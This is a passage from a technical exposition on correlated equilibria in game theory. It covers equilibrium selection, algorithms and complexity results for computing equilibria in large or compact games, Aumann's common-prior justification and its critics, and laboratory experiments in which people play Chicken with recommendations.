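These guarantees don't determine which correlated equilibrium the players approach. In the worked example, regret matching led to (top, right), with payoffs of 2 and 7, because Row happened to switch first. If Column had switched first, the payoffs could have been reversed. A history also has zero correlated regret if it matches the correlated equilibrium with the lowest total payoff, which gives each driver 3.6, or the one with the highest, which gives each driver 5.25.

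Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, call this the selection gap and try to close it for AI agents that learn by trial and error. Their method maximizes the agents' total expected reward subject to a limit on each agent's regret. Each limit has a penalty weight that rises while the agent's regret is above the limit and falls while it is below. Measuring regret directly would require replaying the situation with every alternative action, so a neural network that sees all the agents' actions during training predicts it instead. The penalty is off at the start of training so that the agents try enough actions for the predictions to be meaningful. They report high total rewards in small matrix games, simulated environments with moving particles, and Harvest, a social dilemma from the Melting Pot collection of test environments.

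However, the quantity they limit is stricter than correlated regret. It takes the gain an agent could make by switching actions in each profile played, sets losses to zero, and then averages. In the best correlated equilibrium of Chicken, both drivers stop half the time and exactly one stops the rest of the time. When both stop, each could gain 1 by going, so the measure is 0.5 for each driver. Their correlated regret is zero, because the loss from going when the other driver also goes cancels that gain on average.

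With a limit of zero, only profiles that are Nash equilibria would remain. The drivers' total payoff could then be at most 9, compared with 10.5 in the best correlated equilibrium. A looser limit would allow that equilibrium, but also plans that players have reason to disobey. To select among all correlated equilibria, the method would have to average the gains and losses for each of a player's actions before discarding the negative averages.

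## Storing and computing equilibria when there are many players

Players who learn by playing repeatedly need only their own payoffs and a record of past play. A mediator who wants a correlated equilibrium before the first round must compute one from a description of the game and store it in a form she can draw recommendations from. With many players, the obvious ways of computing and storing it become impractical.

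### One unknown for every action profile

The obvious way is to solve the obedience inequalities directly. This linear program has one unknown for each action profile, namely its probability, and one inequality for each player and each ordered pair of that player's actions. With n players who have m actions each, that makes mⁿ unknowns and nm(m − 1) inequalities:

| Players | Actions each | Unknown probabilities | Obedience inequalities |
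|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 30 | 2 | about 1.07 billion | 60 |
| 60 | 2 | about 10¹⁸ | 120 |
| 30 | 10 | 10³⁰ | 2,700 |

If the mediator has the full payoff table, standard methods solve this program in time polynomial in the size of the table. Finding a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, is PPAD-complete even with two players and a full table, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD. Problems in this class amount to following a path through an enormous network from a known starting point to an end that must exist, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

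Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, object that the linear program's running time looks modest only relative to the size of its input, the payoff table. For thirty players with two actions each, the table has about 32 billion entries.

Large games that people study have much shorter descriptions. If thirty drivers meet at one crossing and each driver's payoff depends only on their own action and how many others go, 60 numbers per driver are enough. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of a few neighbors. If every driver has two neighbors, eight payoffs per driver describe the game. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a separate two-player game against each of the others, uses the same action in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. In a congestion game, players choose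 sets of resources such as roads, and the delay on each road depends on how many players use it.

Even when a game has a short description, the linear program still has a billion unknowns for thirty drivers. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of that description does not have time to write out all these probabilities, so it must find an equilibrium that also has a short description.

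### Ellipsoid against hope

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm turns the elementary existence proof for correlated equilibrium into a computation. In that proof, an observer puts a weight on each player's every switch from one action to another, and her score is the weighted sum of the players' gains from switching. With thirty players and two actions each, she chooses sixty weights.

The algorithm has five steps:

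1. Write down the dual program, which is the observer's problem. She looks for nonnegative weights that give her a score of at least 1 at every action profile. This problem has sixty unknowns and a billion constraints, and the existence proof shows that it has no solution.
2. Search for a solution anyway, using the ellipsoid algorithm. This method keeps a region shaped like a stretched ball that must contain a solution if there is one, and it proposes the center of the region.
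3. Answer each proposal with the product distribution from the existence proof, under which the observer's expected score is exactly zero. A real solution would score at least 1 on average, so the proposal fails. The failed inequality rules out at least half of the region, and the algorithm encloses what remains in a smaller ellipsoid.
4. Stop when the region is too small to contain a solution. By then the algorithm has collected a list of product distributions whose length is polynomial in the numbers of players and actions.
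5. Find a mixture of the listed distributions that satisfies all the obedience inequalities. The failed inequalities already show that no weights give the observer a positive score against every distribution on the list. By duality, some mixture of them therefore holds her score to zero or less for every choice of weights, which makes it a correlated equilibrium. Finding it is a small linear program with one unknown per listed distribution.

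The algorithm is called "ellipsoid against hope" because it searches for a solution that does not exist. To use its result, the mediator draws one of the listed product distributions and then draws each player's action independently from that distribution.

In Chicken, suppose the observer puts equal weight on Column's two switches and, for Row, weight only on the switch from bottom to top. The answer is then for Row always to play top and Column to toss a fair coin. With the mirror-image weights, Column always plays left and Row tosses the coin. Neither answer is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who is sure that the other will stop should always go. But the even mixture of the two, which puts probability 1/2 on (top, left) and 1/4 on each cell where exactly one driver stops, is the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, 10.5. No other mixture of the two is a correlated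 equilibrium.

The answer in step 3 depends only on the observer's weights, so a coordinator can run the search without knowing the payoffs. She sends each product distribution to the players, and each player replies with their expected gains from switching. Hart and Mansour used this idea in 2010 to show that players who know only their own payoffs can reach a correlated equilibrium with a polynomial amount of communication.

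### The two conditions

The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the game meets two conditions. The first, called polynomial type, is that the number of players and the number of actions per player are at most polynomial in the length of the game's description. Otherwise the algorithm would have too many weights to search over.

The second is the polynomial expectation property, which requires a fast method for computing a player's expected payoff under any product distribution. Step 5 needs the expected gain from every switch under every listed distribution. With thirty players, each of these averages covers about 537 million combinations of the others' actions, so adding them up one at a time would be too slow.

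The structure of the game usually provides a shortcut. At the crossing, a driver gets 1 for going alone, −3 for colliding and 0 for waiting. If each other driver k goes independently with probability qₖ, the expected payoff from going is

4 × (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q₂₉) − 3,

which takes about thirty multiplications. In a graphical game, one averages only over the player's neighbors. In a polymatrix game, one adds up the expected payoffs from the separate two-player games. In a congestion game, one needs the probability that exactly r other players use a road, and can compute it by adding the players one at a time. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show that all these classes satisfy the second condition, as do several others, including games of scheduling jobs on machines.

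### From product distributions to a short list of profiles

Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2015), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, describe a flaw that Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar found in the original algorithm in 2010. The probabilities in the product distributions can have many more digits than the payoffs, so a search long enough for the original constraints may stop before it proves that the new constraints have no solution. Stein and colleagues gave a symmetric three-player game on which the algorithm can miss every exact equilibrium. A slightly modified version of the algorithm still finds an ε-correlated equilibrium, in time that grows with the number of digits of accuracy.

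Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired the exact version by replacing each product distribution with a single action profile. Since the observer's average score under the product distribution is zero, at least one profile gives her zero or less. To find one, the algorithm goes through the players in order and fixes an action for each that keeps the expected score at or below zero. Such an action always exists, because the current expected score is an average over that player's actions. With thirty players who have two actions each, there are about a billion profiles, and the algorithm finds a suitable one with at most sixty evaluations of the expected score.

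In the Chicken example, the observer scores 1 at (top, left) and −1 at (top, right), so the algorithm replaces the first product distribution with (top, right). It replaces the second with (bottom, left). Any mixture of these two profiles is a correlated equilibrium, but its total payoff is only 9. The repaired algorithm finds an exact correlated equilibrium but gives no control over which one.

The equilibrium is now a short list of action profiles with their probabilities. The list has at most one more profile than there are obedience inequalities, so at most 61 for thirty players with two actions each. This is because the algorithm returns a corner of the set of correlated equilibria, and a corner cannot have more positive probabilities than there are constraints to determine them.

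The guaranteed running time is polynomial but large. Jiang and Leyton-Brown bound the number of search steps by a multiple of N⁶, where N is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of actions. For thirty players with two actions each, N is 120 and N⁶ is about 3 trillion, while the game has only about a billion action profiles. But doubling the number of players multiplies N⁶ by 64 and the number of profiles by about a billion. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that their estimates could be improved.

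### The best equilibrium can be much harder to find

With a full payoff table, finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is no harder than finding any other. This is not true of games with short descriptions. Suppose each of thirty radio stations chooses one of two frequencies and earns 1 for every neighboring station on the other frequency. One equilibrium that is easy to find has every station choose by tossing its own fair coin. Each neighbor is then equally likely to be on either frequency, so no station can gain by changing its choice.

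The best equilibrium splits the stations between the two frequencies so that as many neighboring pairs as possible differ. This assignment is a Nash equilibrium, because any switch that helped a station would also increase the number of pairs that differ. No distribution can have a higher total payoff, so finding the best correlated equilibrium means finding the best split. This is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast general method for it. With three stations that are all neighbors, the coins give an average total payoff of 3 and the best split gives 4.

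Step 3 of ellipsoid against hope fails when the goal is the highest total payoff. The observer then proposes an upper bound z together with her weights, and each profile's total payoff minus her score must not exceed z. If her weights are all zero, checking the constraints means finding out whether any profile has a total payoff above z. A product distribution with an expected score of zero does not determine this.

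Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in congestion games and in graphical games, even those where each player has only a few neighbors. They also found classes of games in which it is easy, including symmetric games and graphical games on networks that resemble trees. The crossing with thirty drivers is symmetric, so renaming the drivers in an equilibrium produces another equilibrium with the same total payoff, and so does averaging over all the ways of renaming them. The mediator therefore needs to choose only one probability for each possible number of drivers who go, draw a number, and pick that many drivers at random. This reduces the billion unknowns to 31 and the sixty inequalities to two.

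### Checking a candidate

If a proposed equilibrium is a short list of profiles, a recipient can check it quickly without repeating the computation that produced it. Computing a player's correlated regret takes only one best response for each distinct recommendation to that player on the list.

With thirty players, two actions each, and a list of 61 profiles, the checker needs each player's payoff at each listed profile and the payoff that player would get by switching to the other action, or 3,660 payoffs in total. It needs no other payoffs from the game's roughly one billion profiles.

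Checking a player's regret takes at most one best-response computation per profile on the list, however many actions the player has. Suppose a commuter crosses a city grid ten blocks east and ten blocks north. She has 184,756 shortest routes, so a table of her pairwise regrets would have about 34 billion entries. If the mediator uses fifty traffic plans, it recommends at most fifty different routes to her. For each route, the checker averages the delays on every road over the plans that assign her that route, then solves one shortest-path problem.

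Jiang and Leyton-Brown point out that a mixture of product distributions can take more work to check, because each product distribution may give positive probability to every profile in the game. The checker then needs the same fast method for computing expected payoffs that the algorithm uses.

### How short the list can be

The limit of one plus the number of inequalities still grows with the number of actions. For two players with N actions each, it is 1 + 2N(N − 1), which is useless because the game has only N² profiles. An approximate equilibrium can have a much shorter list, and how short depends on whether players may base their deviations on their recommendations.

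A short list of profiles that approximates a coarse correlated equilibrium can be found by drawing k profiles at random from an exact one. The average gain in the sample from switching to any fixed action is then within about 1/√k of the true gain. There are only 2N fixed actions, so a list of order log N/ε² keeps all the gains below ε at once. The same argument for correlated equilibrium would have to cover all Nᴺ deviation rules of each player and would need a list longer than N. Babichenko and colleagues found a better argument that gives a list of order log²N/ε⁴.

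In November 2026, Soleymani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The result holds when N is large and ε is small, but not so small that the list would exceed √N profiles. If each player makes 53 yes-or-no decisions, N is about 10¹⁶. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, a coarse correlated equilibrium then needs about 3,700 profiles and a correlated equilibrium about 14 million. Halving ε multiplies the first number by 4 and the second by 16.

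The games that need long lists are generated at random. For each cell of an N × N table, a fair coin toss decides whether Row wins 1 from Column or loses 1 to him. Suppose N is 1,000 and the mediator combines one of Row's recommendations with only seven columns. A given row wins against all seven with probability 1/128, so about eight of the 1,000 rows do. The chance that none does is about 0.0004. When Row hears this recommendation, she can therefore almost certainly switch to a row that beats all seven columns.

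Column has the same opportunity when his recommendation narrows down Row's action. The game is zero-sum, so the players' payoffs from obeying cancel when we add their regrets. If both could always win by deviating, the regrets would add up to 2.

Row's gain stays small only if each of her recommendations leaves many columns possible. Against s equally likely columns, the best of N random rows gains about √(log N/s), so keeping the gain below ε requires s of order log N/ε². Each row the mediator uses must therefore contain at least s listed profiles, each in a different column. Each of those columns must likewise contain at least s listed profiles, so the list has at least s² profiles, which is of order log²N/ε⁴.

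This count assumes that the listed profiles are equally likely. The full proof allows any probabilities and shows that nearly all large random games of this kind need such long lists. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, Row cannot use her recommendation to narrow down the columns, so s profiles are enough.

If each player independently randomizes over s actions, the result is also a list of s² profiles. So in these games, letting the mediator correlate the actions shortens the list by at most a constant factor.

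After T rounds, the frequencies of play give positive probability to at most T profiles. The result therefore implies that if T is well below log²N/ε⁴, these frequencies cannot form an ε-correlated equilibrium in these random games, whatever learning rule the players used. The limit does not apply to the average, over the rounds, of the product distributions given by the players' mixed strategies, because a single product distribution can give positive probability to a huge number of profiles.

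### Players with exponentially many actions

In many games an action is a complete plan, so the number of actions is exponential in the length of the game's description and the ellipsoid against hope algorithm does not apply. A player with thirty yes-or-no decisions has about a billion plans, but these are the corners of a thirty-dimensional cube, which can be described with sixty linear inequalities. In a polytope game, each player chooses a point in a region defined by linear inequalities, and their payoff is linear in their own point.

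Papadimitriou and Roughgarden left open whether there is a fast way to find correlated equilibria in games with so many actions. Two related papers from 2026 address the question. The first, *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, May 2026), showed that in games with concave payoffs, finding a correlated equilibrium is at least as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction, a function that brings any two points closer together. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than PPAD-hardness, since contraction problems may be easier than PPAD-complete ones.

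In October, the same six researchers proved the stronger result that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium of a polytope game is PPAD-complete, and therefore as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*). The November revision of their May paper includes these theorems.

A fast algorithm has to write down its answer, so the theorem is about lists of at most L^C profiles, where L is the length of the game's description and C is any fixed number. Finding such a list is PPAD-hard if ε must be exponentially small in L. It is also PPAD-hard for ε = L^(−c), where c depends on C, assuming the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. Under this conjecture, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy even most of the gates in a circuit with feedback loops. OpenAI has announced a proof of the conjecture.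 For two players with concave quadratic payoffs, the hardness result for ε = L^(−c) holds without it.

For a fixed ε, the learning methods of 2023 find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time. The problem becomes hard in this sense when the required accuracy increases with the size of the game.

### Why correlation does not make the problem easy

The proof uses a game of imitation based on a continuous function f from a cube to itself. Row chooses a point x in the cube and Column chooses a point y. Row loses the squared distance between x and y, and Column loses the squared distance between y and f(x). In a Nash equilibrium x = y and y = f(x), so x = f(x). Finding such a fixed point is PPAD-hard in general.

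In a correlated equilibrium, the best response to a recommendation is the average of the points the player is trying to copy. Each recommended x is therefore an average of possible values of y, and each recommended y is an average of possible values of f(x), so every recommended x is an average of values of f at other recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set of points with this property a fixed set.

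A fixed set does not have to contain a fixed point. If f(x) = 1 − x on the interval from 0 to 1, the only fixed point is 1/2, but {0, 1} is a fixed set because f exchanges the two points. Fixed sets might therefore be easier to find than fixed points. To rule this out, the proof slows the function down, replacing f with

(1 − α)x + αf(x)

for a small α. The fixed points remain the same. In the example with α = 0.1, every point moves a fifth of the way toward 1/2. The point of a set that lies farthest from 1/2 can't be an average of the images, which all lie closer, so only {1/2} is left.

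Slowing the function also deals with longer cycles. If k points form a cycle and each step has length at most α, they all lie within kα of each other. Since f is continuous, it displaces them all by nearly the same amount. The displacements around a cycle add up to zero, so each is close to zero, and every point in the cycle is nearly a fixed point.

General fixed sets are harder because each point may be an average of several images. The proof therefore combines copies of f with several values of α into one larger function, which forces the same averaging proportions to work for all of them. The researchers credit OpenAI's GPT-6.0 Astra model with this step, which they then simplified.

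The same construction gives a lower bound that requires no assumption about PPAD. An algorithm that can only query payoffs at chosen points needs a number of queries nearly exponential in the cube's dimension to reach the same accuracy with a list of polynomial length.

These results do not settle the case of extensive-form games, in which players move in sequence and a plan specifies a move for every situation. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that learning cannot find precise equilibria quickly in these games. When an adversary fixes the payoffs in advance, reducing average correlated regret to ε takes a number of rounds exponential in a power of the game's size or of 1/ε, whichever is smaller. An algorithm given the whole game as input might still be faster.

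### Smaller classes of deviations

The problem becomes easier if the equilibrium has to withstand only some deviation rules. Anagnostides and colleagues discuss algorithms for rules that can be described with a moderate number of parameters, such as linear functions of the recommended point or polynomials of low degree. These algorithms use a generalized version of ellipsoid against hope, in which the observer proposes a deviation rule φ for each player instead of weights on switches.

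To answer a proposal, the algorithm needs a distribution over the player's points under which the player gains nothing by applying φ, whatever the others do. When payoffs are linear, it is enough that the average of φ(x) equals the average of x. To get close to this, one can start from any point x₀, apply φ repeatedly, and give the first M points equal probability. Applying φ to each of these points shifts the sequence by one place, so the average changes only by (x_M − x₀)/M. For φ(x) = 1 − x and a start at 0, the points alternate between 0 and 1, so when M is even the average is 1/2 both before and after applying φ. High accuracy would require a very large M, so in that case the algorithm runs a second ellipsoid search inside the first.

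The table below shows how the difficulty depends on the payoffs and the deviations. "Fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the game and the number of digits of accuracy.

| Payoff as a function of the player's own point | All deviation rules | Rules with few parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | PPAD-complete at high accuracy | Fast |
| Concave and quadratic | PPAD-hard at high accuracy | Fast if the number of players is fixed |
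| Concave in general | PPAD-hard at high accuracy | Polynomial in 1/ε if the number of players is fixed; at high accuracy, as hard as finding the fixed point of a contraction |

The easier concepts can miss simple deviations. A player with two yes-or-no decisions has four plans, which form the corners of a square. A linear rule that keeps three corners fixed must also keep the fourth fixed, even if the rule can add a constant. Testing only linear rules therefore cannot directly show that the player would gain by deviating from one recommended plan and following the other three.

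## Whether players have reason to follow the recommendations

The obedience inequalities ensure that no player gains by disobeying if everyone else obeys, but they give a player no reason to expect the others to obey. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to ignore the mediator and play a Nash equilibrium. In Chicken, for example, if Column ignores his recommendations and plays his mixed Nash strategy, Row loses nothing by doing the same.

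In 1987 Aumann justified correlated equilibrium without assuming a mediator. He asked what an outside observer would expect to see if several rational players, each with some private information, chose the actions they thought best.

### Aumann's theorem

The theorem has four premises:

1. There is a finite list of possible states of the world. Each state settles everything that any player might be uncertain about, including the action that each player takes.
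2. Each player's private information sorts the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the true state but cannot tell the states within the group apart. Players know their own actions, so a player's action is the same throughout a group.
3. The players have a common prior. Before they receive any information, they all assign the same probabilities to the states.
4. In every state, each player's action gives the highest expected payoff available, given that player's information.

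Under these premises, the distribution over action profiles is a correlated equilibrium. Let f be any deviation rule for any player. The player takes a single action j throughout each group of states, so f prescribes a single alternative, f(j). By premise 4, j has at least as high an expected payoff as f(j), given that group. Weighting these inequalities by the prior probabilities of the groups and adding them up shows that the player's overall expected payoff is at least as high as it would be under f. So no player can gain from any deviation rule, which is the definition of a correlated equilibrium.

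The last step depends on the common prior, because each player's inequalities use that player's own prior, and the inequalities all describe the same distribution only if the priors coincide. Aumann notes that rationality in every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality, since nobody can think it possible that someone is irrational, or that someone else thinks this possible.

One of his examples gives a probability of 0.3 to each of three cells of a two-by-two table and 0.1 to the fourth. If the fourth cell is the crash, this is a correlated equilibrium of Chicken. Row sometimes thinks that Column is equally likely to stop or go, and she stops. At other times she thinks that he will stop with probability 3/4, and she goes. Neither player randomizes, and Column never knows which of the two beliefs Row holds. In a mixed Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the players act as if everyone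 knew everyone else's beliefs.

### Conditioning on one's own choice

In this model, Row predicts Column's choice from information that includes her own choice, so she can seem to learn what he will do by observing what she does. Aumann replied that she conditions on the facts that led to her choice. Suppose she stops because she has seen Column driving fast. She can infer from his speed that he will probably go, and her decision to stop gives her no further evidence about what he will do.

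Row's choice belongs in the description of the state because Column does not know it. He has to consider what she would do under each piece of information she might have, and she has to consider how he does this. The model describes the game from the point of view of an observer who does not know what the players will choose, and the players remain free to choose.

Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, points out that the theorem needs the further assumption that a player's belief about the others stays the same whichever action the player considers. Suppose the two players in Aumann's prisoner's dilemma are so alike that each expects both to make the same choice. If Row changed her prediction of Column's choice with each option, she would compare 2 from (top, left) with 1 from (bottom, right) and play top. The theorem assumes that she holds her belief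 fixed, so bottom gives her at least 1 more than top whatever she believes.

### The common prior

Aumann regards the common prior as the only premise that does not follow from the Bayesian approach, in which people assign probabilities to everything uncertain and update them on evidence. Economists call this premise the Harsanyi doctrine, after John Harsanyi, who used it in his 1960s work on games with incomplete information.

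Aumann gives several reasons for accepting the common prior assumption. Tastes are personal, but people criticize each other for wishful thinking and ask experts for probabilities, so it makes sense to strive for unbiased estimates. People with different information can reasonably hold different probabilities, but he sees no rational basis for people who have always had the same information to disagree. He also argues that economists already rely on the assumption in most of their work, usually without stating it.

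He also shows what happens without it, using this zero-sum game:

| | left | center | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| **middle** | −2, 2 | 9, −9 | −9, 9 |
| **bottom** | −2, 2 | −9, 9 | 9, −9 |

Row can guarantee herself at least 1 by playing top, and Column can hold her to at most 1 by playing left, so (top, left) is the obvious outcome and the only correlated equilibrium. Suppose instead that the players avoid top and left. Row assigns probability 1/3 to each of the two cells where she wins 9 and 1/6 to each of the two where she loses 9. Column has the opposite prior, with 1/3 on each cell where he wins. When Row plays middle, she thinks Column plays center with probability 2/3, so she expects 3 from middle, 2 from top and −3 from bottom. Column's calculation is the same, so each player expects to gain 3 and neither wants to switch.

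Aumann calls this a subjective correlated equilibrium. Each player has zero correlated regret under their own prior, but no single distribution over these four cells gives both of them zero regret. Whatever the true frequencies are, Row could get 2 for certain by always playing top, and Column could do the same by always playing left. Their actual payoffs sum to zero, so their correlated regrets sum to at least 4, and at least one of them has a regret of 2 or more.

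Differing priors allow almost anything in other games too. An action is weakly dominated if another action is never worse and sometimes better. Aumann states that any two-player game without such actions has a subjective correlated equilibrium in which both players expect nearly their highest possible payoff. In Chicken, suppose Row puts probability 0.97 on the cell where she goes and Column stops, and 0.01 on each of the others. Column's prior is the mirror image. Each then expects a payoff of 6.87 out of a possible 7, but both may go and crash.

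Hédoin objects that the case for the common prior is purely formal. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, on which Aumann builds, treats probabilities as personal judgments. Two people might converge on the odds of a lottery or a frequent natural event, but the right probabilities for a social event depend on what the participants believe, including about each other. Even if Ann has excellent criteria for choosing a prior, she should use them to predict Bob only if she thinks he uses them too.

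Hédoin also reports a dispute between Aumann and the economist Faruk Gul about what a prior is. Gul objected that if the players really held these beliefs at some earlier time, there is no reason they should have been identical, and that if the prior is only a way to describe their current beliefs, it is unclear what it means for them to share one. Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical. He showed that a common prior must exist if players with the same information always have the same probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule. Hédoin considers this close to assuming the conclusion.

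There is also evidence against the assumption that players share a prior. If traders shared a prior and processed information correctly, they would not trade risky assets merely because their information differs, since an offer to trade would reveal what the other side knows. Yet people do seem to make such trades. Hédoin suggests that a common prior may come from a shared culture or community. A trusted mediator who announces the distribution also supplies one, so the dispute mainly concerns Aumann's claim that rational players reach a correlated equilibrium on their own.

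### Betting against players who disagree

Nau and McCardle's no-arbitrage argument derives a common prior instead of assuming one. It requires only that the players, as a group, not accept side bets that give an outside observer a sure profit. These bets are on the difference between the payoff of the action a player chooses and the payoff of an alternative.

In Aumann's zero-sum game, the observer bets one unit with each player against every switch to top or left. At each of the four cells with a 9, the loser pays her 11 and she pays the winner 7, so she keeps 4. She gains 1 or 3 at the cells where exactly one player chose top or left, and no money changes hands at (top, left). She never loses money, and the players can avoid losing only at the correlated equilibrium.

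Nau and McCardle distinguish the requirement that players avoid sure losses as a group from a weaker one, under which each player avoids sure losses individually and it is common knowledge that they all do. The weaker requirement still allows players to have different priors. An observer can check the group requirement from the bets that players accept, without asking what they believe.

It is less clear why an individual player should care about it. Row thinks she will win with probability 2/3, so she expects to gain 2/3 × 7 − 1/3 × 11 = 1 from the observer's bet. Column expects the same gain. Each enters the bet willingly and thinks the other will pay for it.

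### Players who misread their information

Mistakes can also lead players with a common prior to behave as if their priors differed. *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures* (Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos, 1992) studies players who take information at face value and do not consider what they would have learned in other circumstances.

Their example is matching pennies, where Row wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. There are six states. States 1 and 6 have probability 1/5 each and the other four have 3/20 each:

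| State | Row plays | Column plays | States that Row thinks possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top | left | 1 |
| 2 | top | right | 1, 2 |
| 3 | top | right | 1, 3 |
| 4 | bottom | left | 4, 6 |
| 5 | bottom | left | 5, 6 |
| 6 | bottom | right | 6 |

In state 2, Row learns that the state is 1 or 2. In state 1 she would have learned that it was 1, so she should conclude that it is 2 and that Column is playing right. Instead she assigns probability 4/7 to state 1 and expects to win 1/7. She expects a positive payoff in every state but loses 1/5 on average. Column processes his information correctly and expects 1/5 in every state. Row's correlated regret under the true distribution is 2/5, because playing the opposite action every time would turn her average loss of 1/5 into an average gain of 1/5.

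Brandenburger and colleagues proved that any equilibrium in which players share a common prior but make errors has a counterpart in which they make no errors but have different priors. The players make the same choices and expect the same payoffs in both. The converse also holds, so someone who doubts that rational people with the same information can disagree can attribute the disagreement to mistakes instead.

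Not all errors enlarge the set of outcomes. In the states where Row plays top, counting the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3} once each covers states 2 and 3 once but state 1 twice, and the only correction is to give the group {1} a weight of −1. If a player never rules out the true state and knows their own action, and if nonnegative weights always suffice, the errors lead only to correlated equilibria. If negative weights are necessary, errors can lead to many other outcomes. In matching pennies, the only correlated equilibrium gives each cell probability 1/4, but errors like Row's can produce any distribution that gives all four cells positive probability.

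### Laboratory tests

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, had people play Chicken in a laboratory. In some treatments, they publicly announced a distribution and gave each player a private recommendation drawn from it. Without recommendations, play was very close to the mixed Nash equilibrium. In one treatment with recommendations, the distribution was a correlated equilibrium that gave higher payoffs than any mixture of Nash equilibria that treats both players equally.

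According to Forges and Ray, subjects followed about 75 percent of these "good" recommendations but only 53 percent of the "bad" ones, which came from a device that was not a correlated equilibrium. Someone who tosses a coin matches half of all recommendations by chance, so 53 percent is close to the rate expected if the recommendations had no influence. If some subjects always obeyed and the rest tossed coins, a rate of 75 percent would mean that half of the subjects always obeyed.

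Duffy and Feltovich concluded that subjects typically follow recommendations only if these come from a correlated equilibrium with higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. The obedience inequalities require only that the recommendations come from a correlated equilibrium. The payoff condition makes sense because it is also an equilibrium for all players to ignore the mediator. In the earlier Chicken game, drivers in the worst correlated equilibrium would raise their payoffs from 3.6 to 4.67 if they ignored the mediator together and played the mixed Nash equilibrium.

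Forges and Ray also describe an experiment from 2024 in which Bone, Drouvelis, Gürgüç and Ray compared a public device with a private one. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 14 if both stop and 2 if both go. If only one goes, that player gets 17 and the other 11. The public device picks one player at random to go. The private device puts probability 1/3 on each outcome except both going. Under either device, each player's expected payoff is 14, compared with 13.25 in the mixed Nash equilibrium.

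The experimenters chose the payoffs so that, under the private device, obeying "go" and obeying "stop" are each worth 3 more than disobeying. Subjects nevertheless followed 75 percent of the recommendations to stop and 65 percent of those to go. The disobedience of the other subjects may explain the difference. The last two columns of this table use the observed rates in place of full obedience:

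| Player hears | Obey, if the other obeys | Disobey, if the other obeys | Obey, at observed rates | Disobey, at observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | 17 | 14 | 13.25 | 13.25 |
| stop | 12.5 | 9.5 | 12.65 | 10.25 |

A player told to "go" knows that the other player was told to "stop". If the other player goes anyway a quarter of the time, going is no better than stopping. Obeying "stop" still gives a payoff 2.4 higher than disobeying.

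This calculation doesn't show that subjects reasoned this way. Forges and Ray stress how hard it is to tell why people obey or disobey. Subjects may not understand the conditional probabilities, care about expected payoffs, or trust the other player to be rational. They may also obey because they think the experimenter wants them to, although the low rate of obedience to bad recommendations suggests this isn't the only reason.

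Other experiments that Forges and Ray survey vary one of these factors at a time. Anbarci, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018) found that subjects were less likely to follow recommendations when the two players' payoffs were more unequal or when they lost less by disobeying. *Coordination via correlation* (Duffy, Lai and Lim, 2017) compared recommendations that named actions with coded signals that had no direct link to the actions. In theory, recommendations can replace any system of signals, but more subjects coordinated when the device named actions, especially if they played with a new partner each time.

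Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta (2020) tested coarse correlated equilibrium in games much like Moulin and Vial's. Fewer than 10 percent of pairs committed to the device, although about 70 percent of subjects accepted a lottery with the same prizes when they chose alone. Of the subjects who rejected the device, 77 percent played the Nash equilibrium. In two of the device's three outcomes a player does not "win", which may have discouraged subjects from committing.

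### What a small regret means for obedience

If the regret is ε, a player can gain at most ε by disobeying when everyone else obeys. If there is a chance δ that at least one of the others disobeys, at most δ of the probability moves between cells. By the earlier bound on such moves, the player's regret can then be as large as ε + 2Dδ, where D is the most that a player can gain or lose by changing only their own action. In Chicken, D is 2, so disobedience in 5 percent of draws could raise the regret by as much as 0.2.

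The effect in a particular plan can be much smaller. Suppose that under Aumann's one-third plan, Column disobeys each recommendation a fraction d of the time. Row still has reason to obey a recommendation to go as long as d is at most 1/3, and always has reason to obey a recommendation to stop.

Uncertain payoffs raise a similar problem. Im and colleagues define a chance-constrained correlated equilibrium, in which each obedience inequality must hold with at least a chosen probability α. They model the uncertainty as one normally distributed error per player, which shifts all of that player's gains from switching. The inequalities remain linear, so standard methods can still find the best plan.

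Suppose the error in Chicken has a standard deviation of 0.5. In the best ordinary correlated equilibrium, a driver told to stop expects the same payoff from going, so the driver would gain by going whenever the error is positive, which is half the time. With α = 0.9, the mediator has to lower the probability that both stop from 0.5 to about 0.29, and each driver's expected payoff falls from 5.25 to 4.94. With α = 0.99, no plan qualifies.

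The guarantee applies to each player separately. If three players have independent errors and each has an inequality with no slack beyond the safety margin, the probability that all three have reason to obey is only 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

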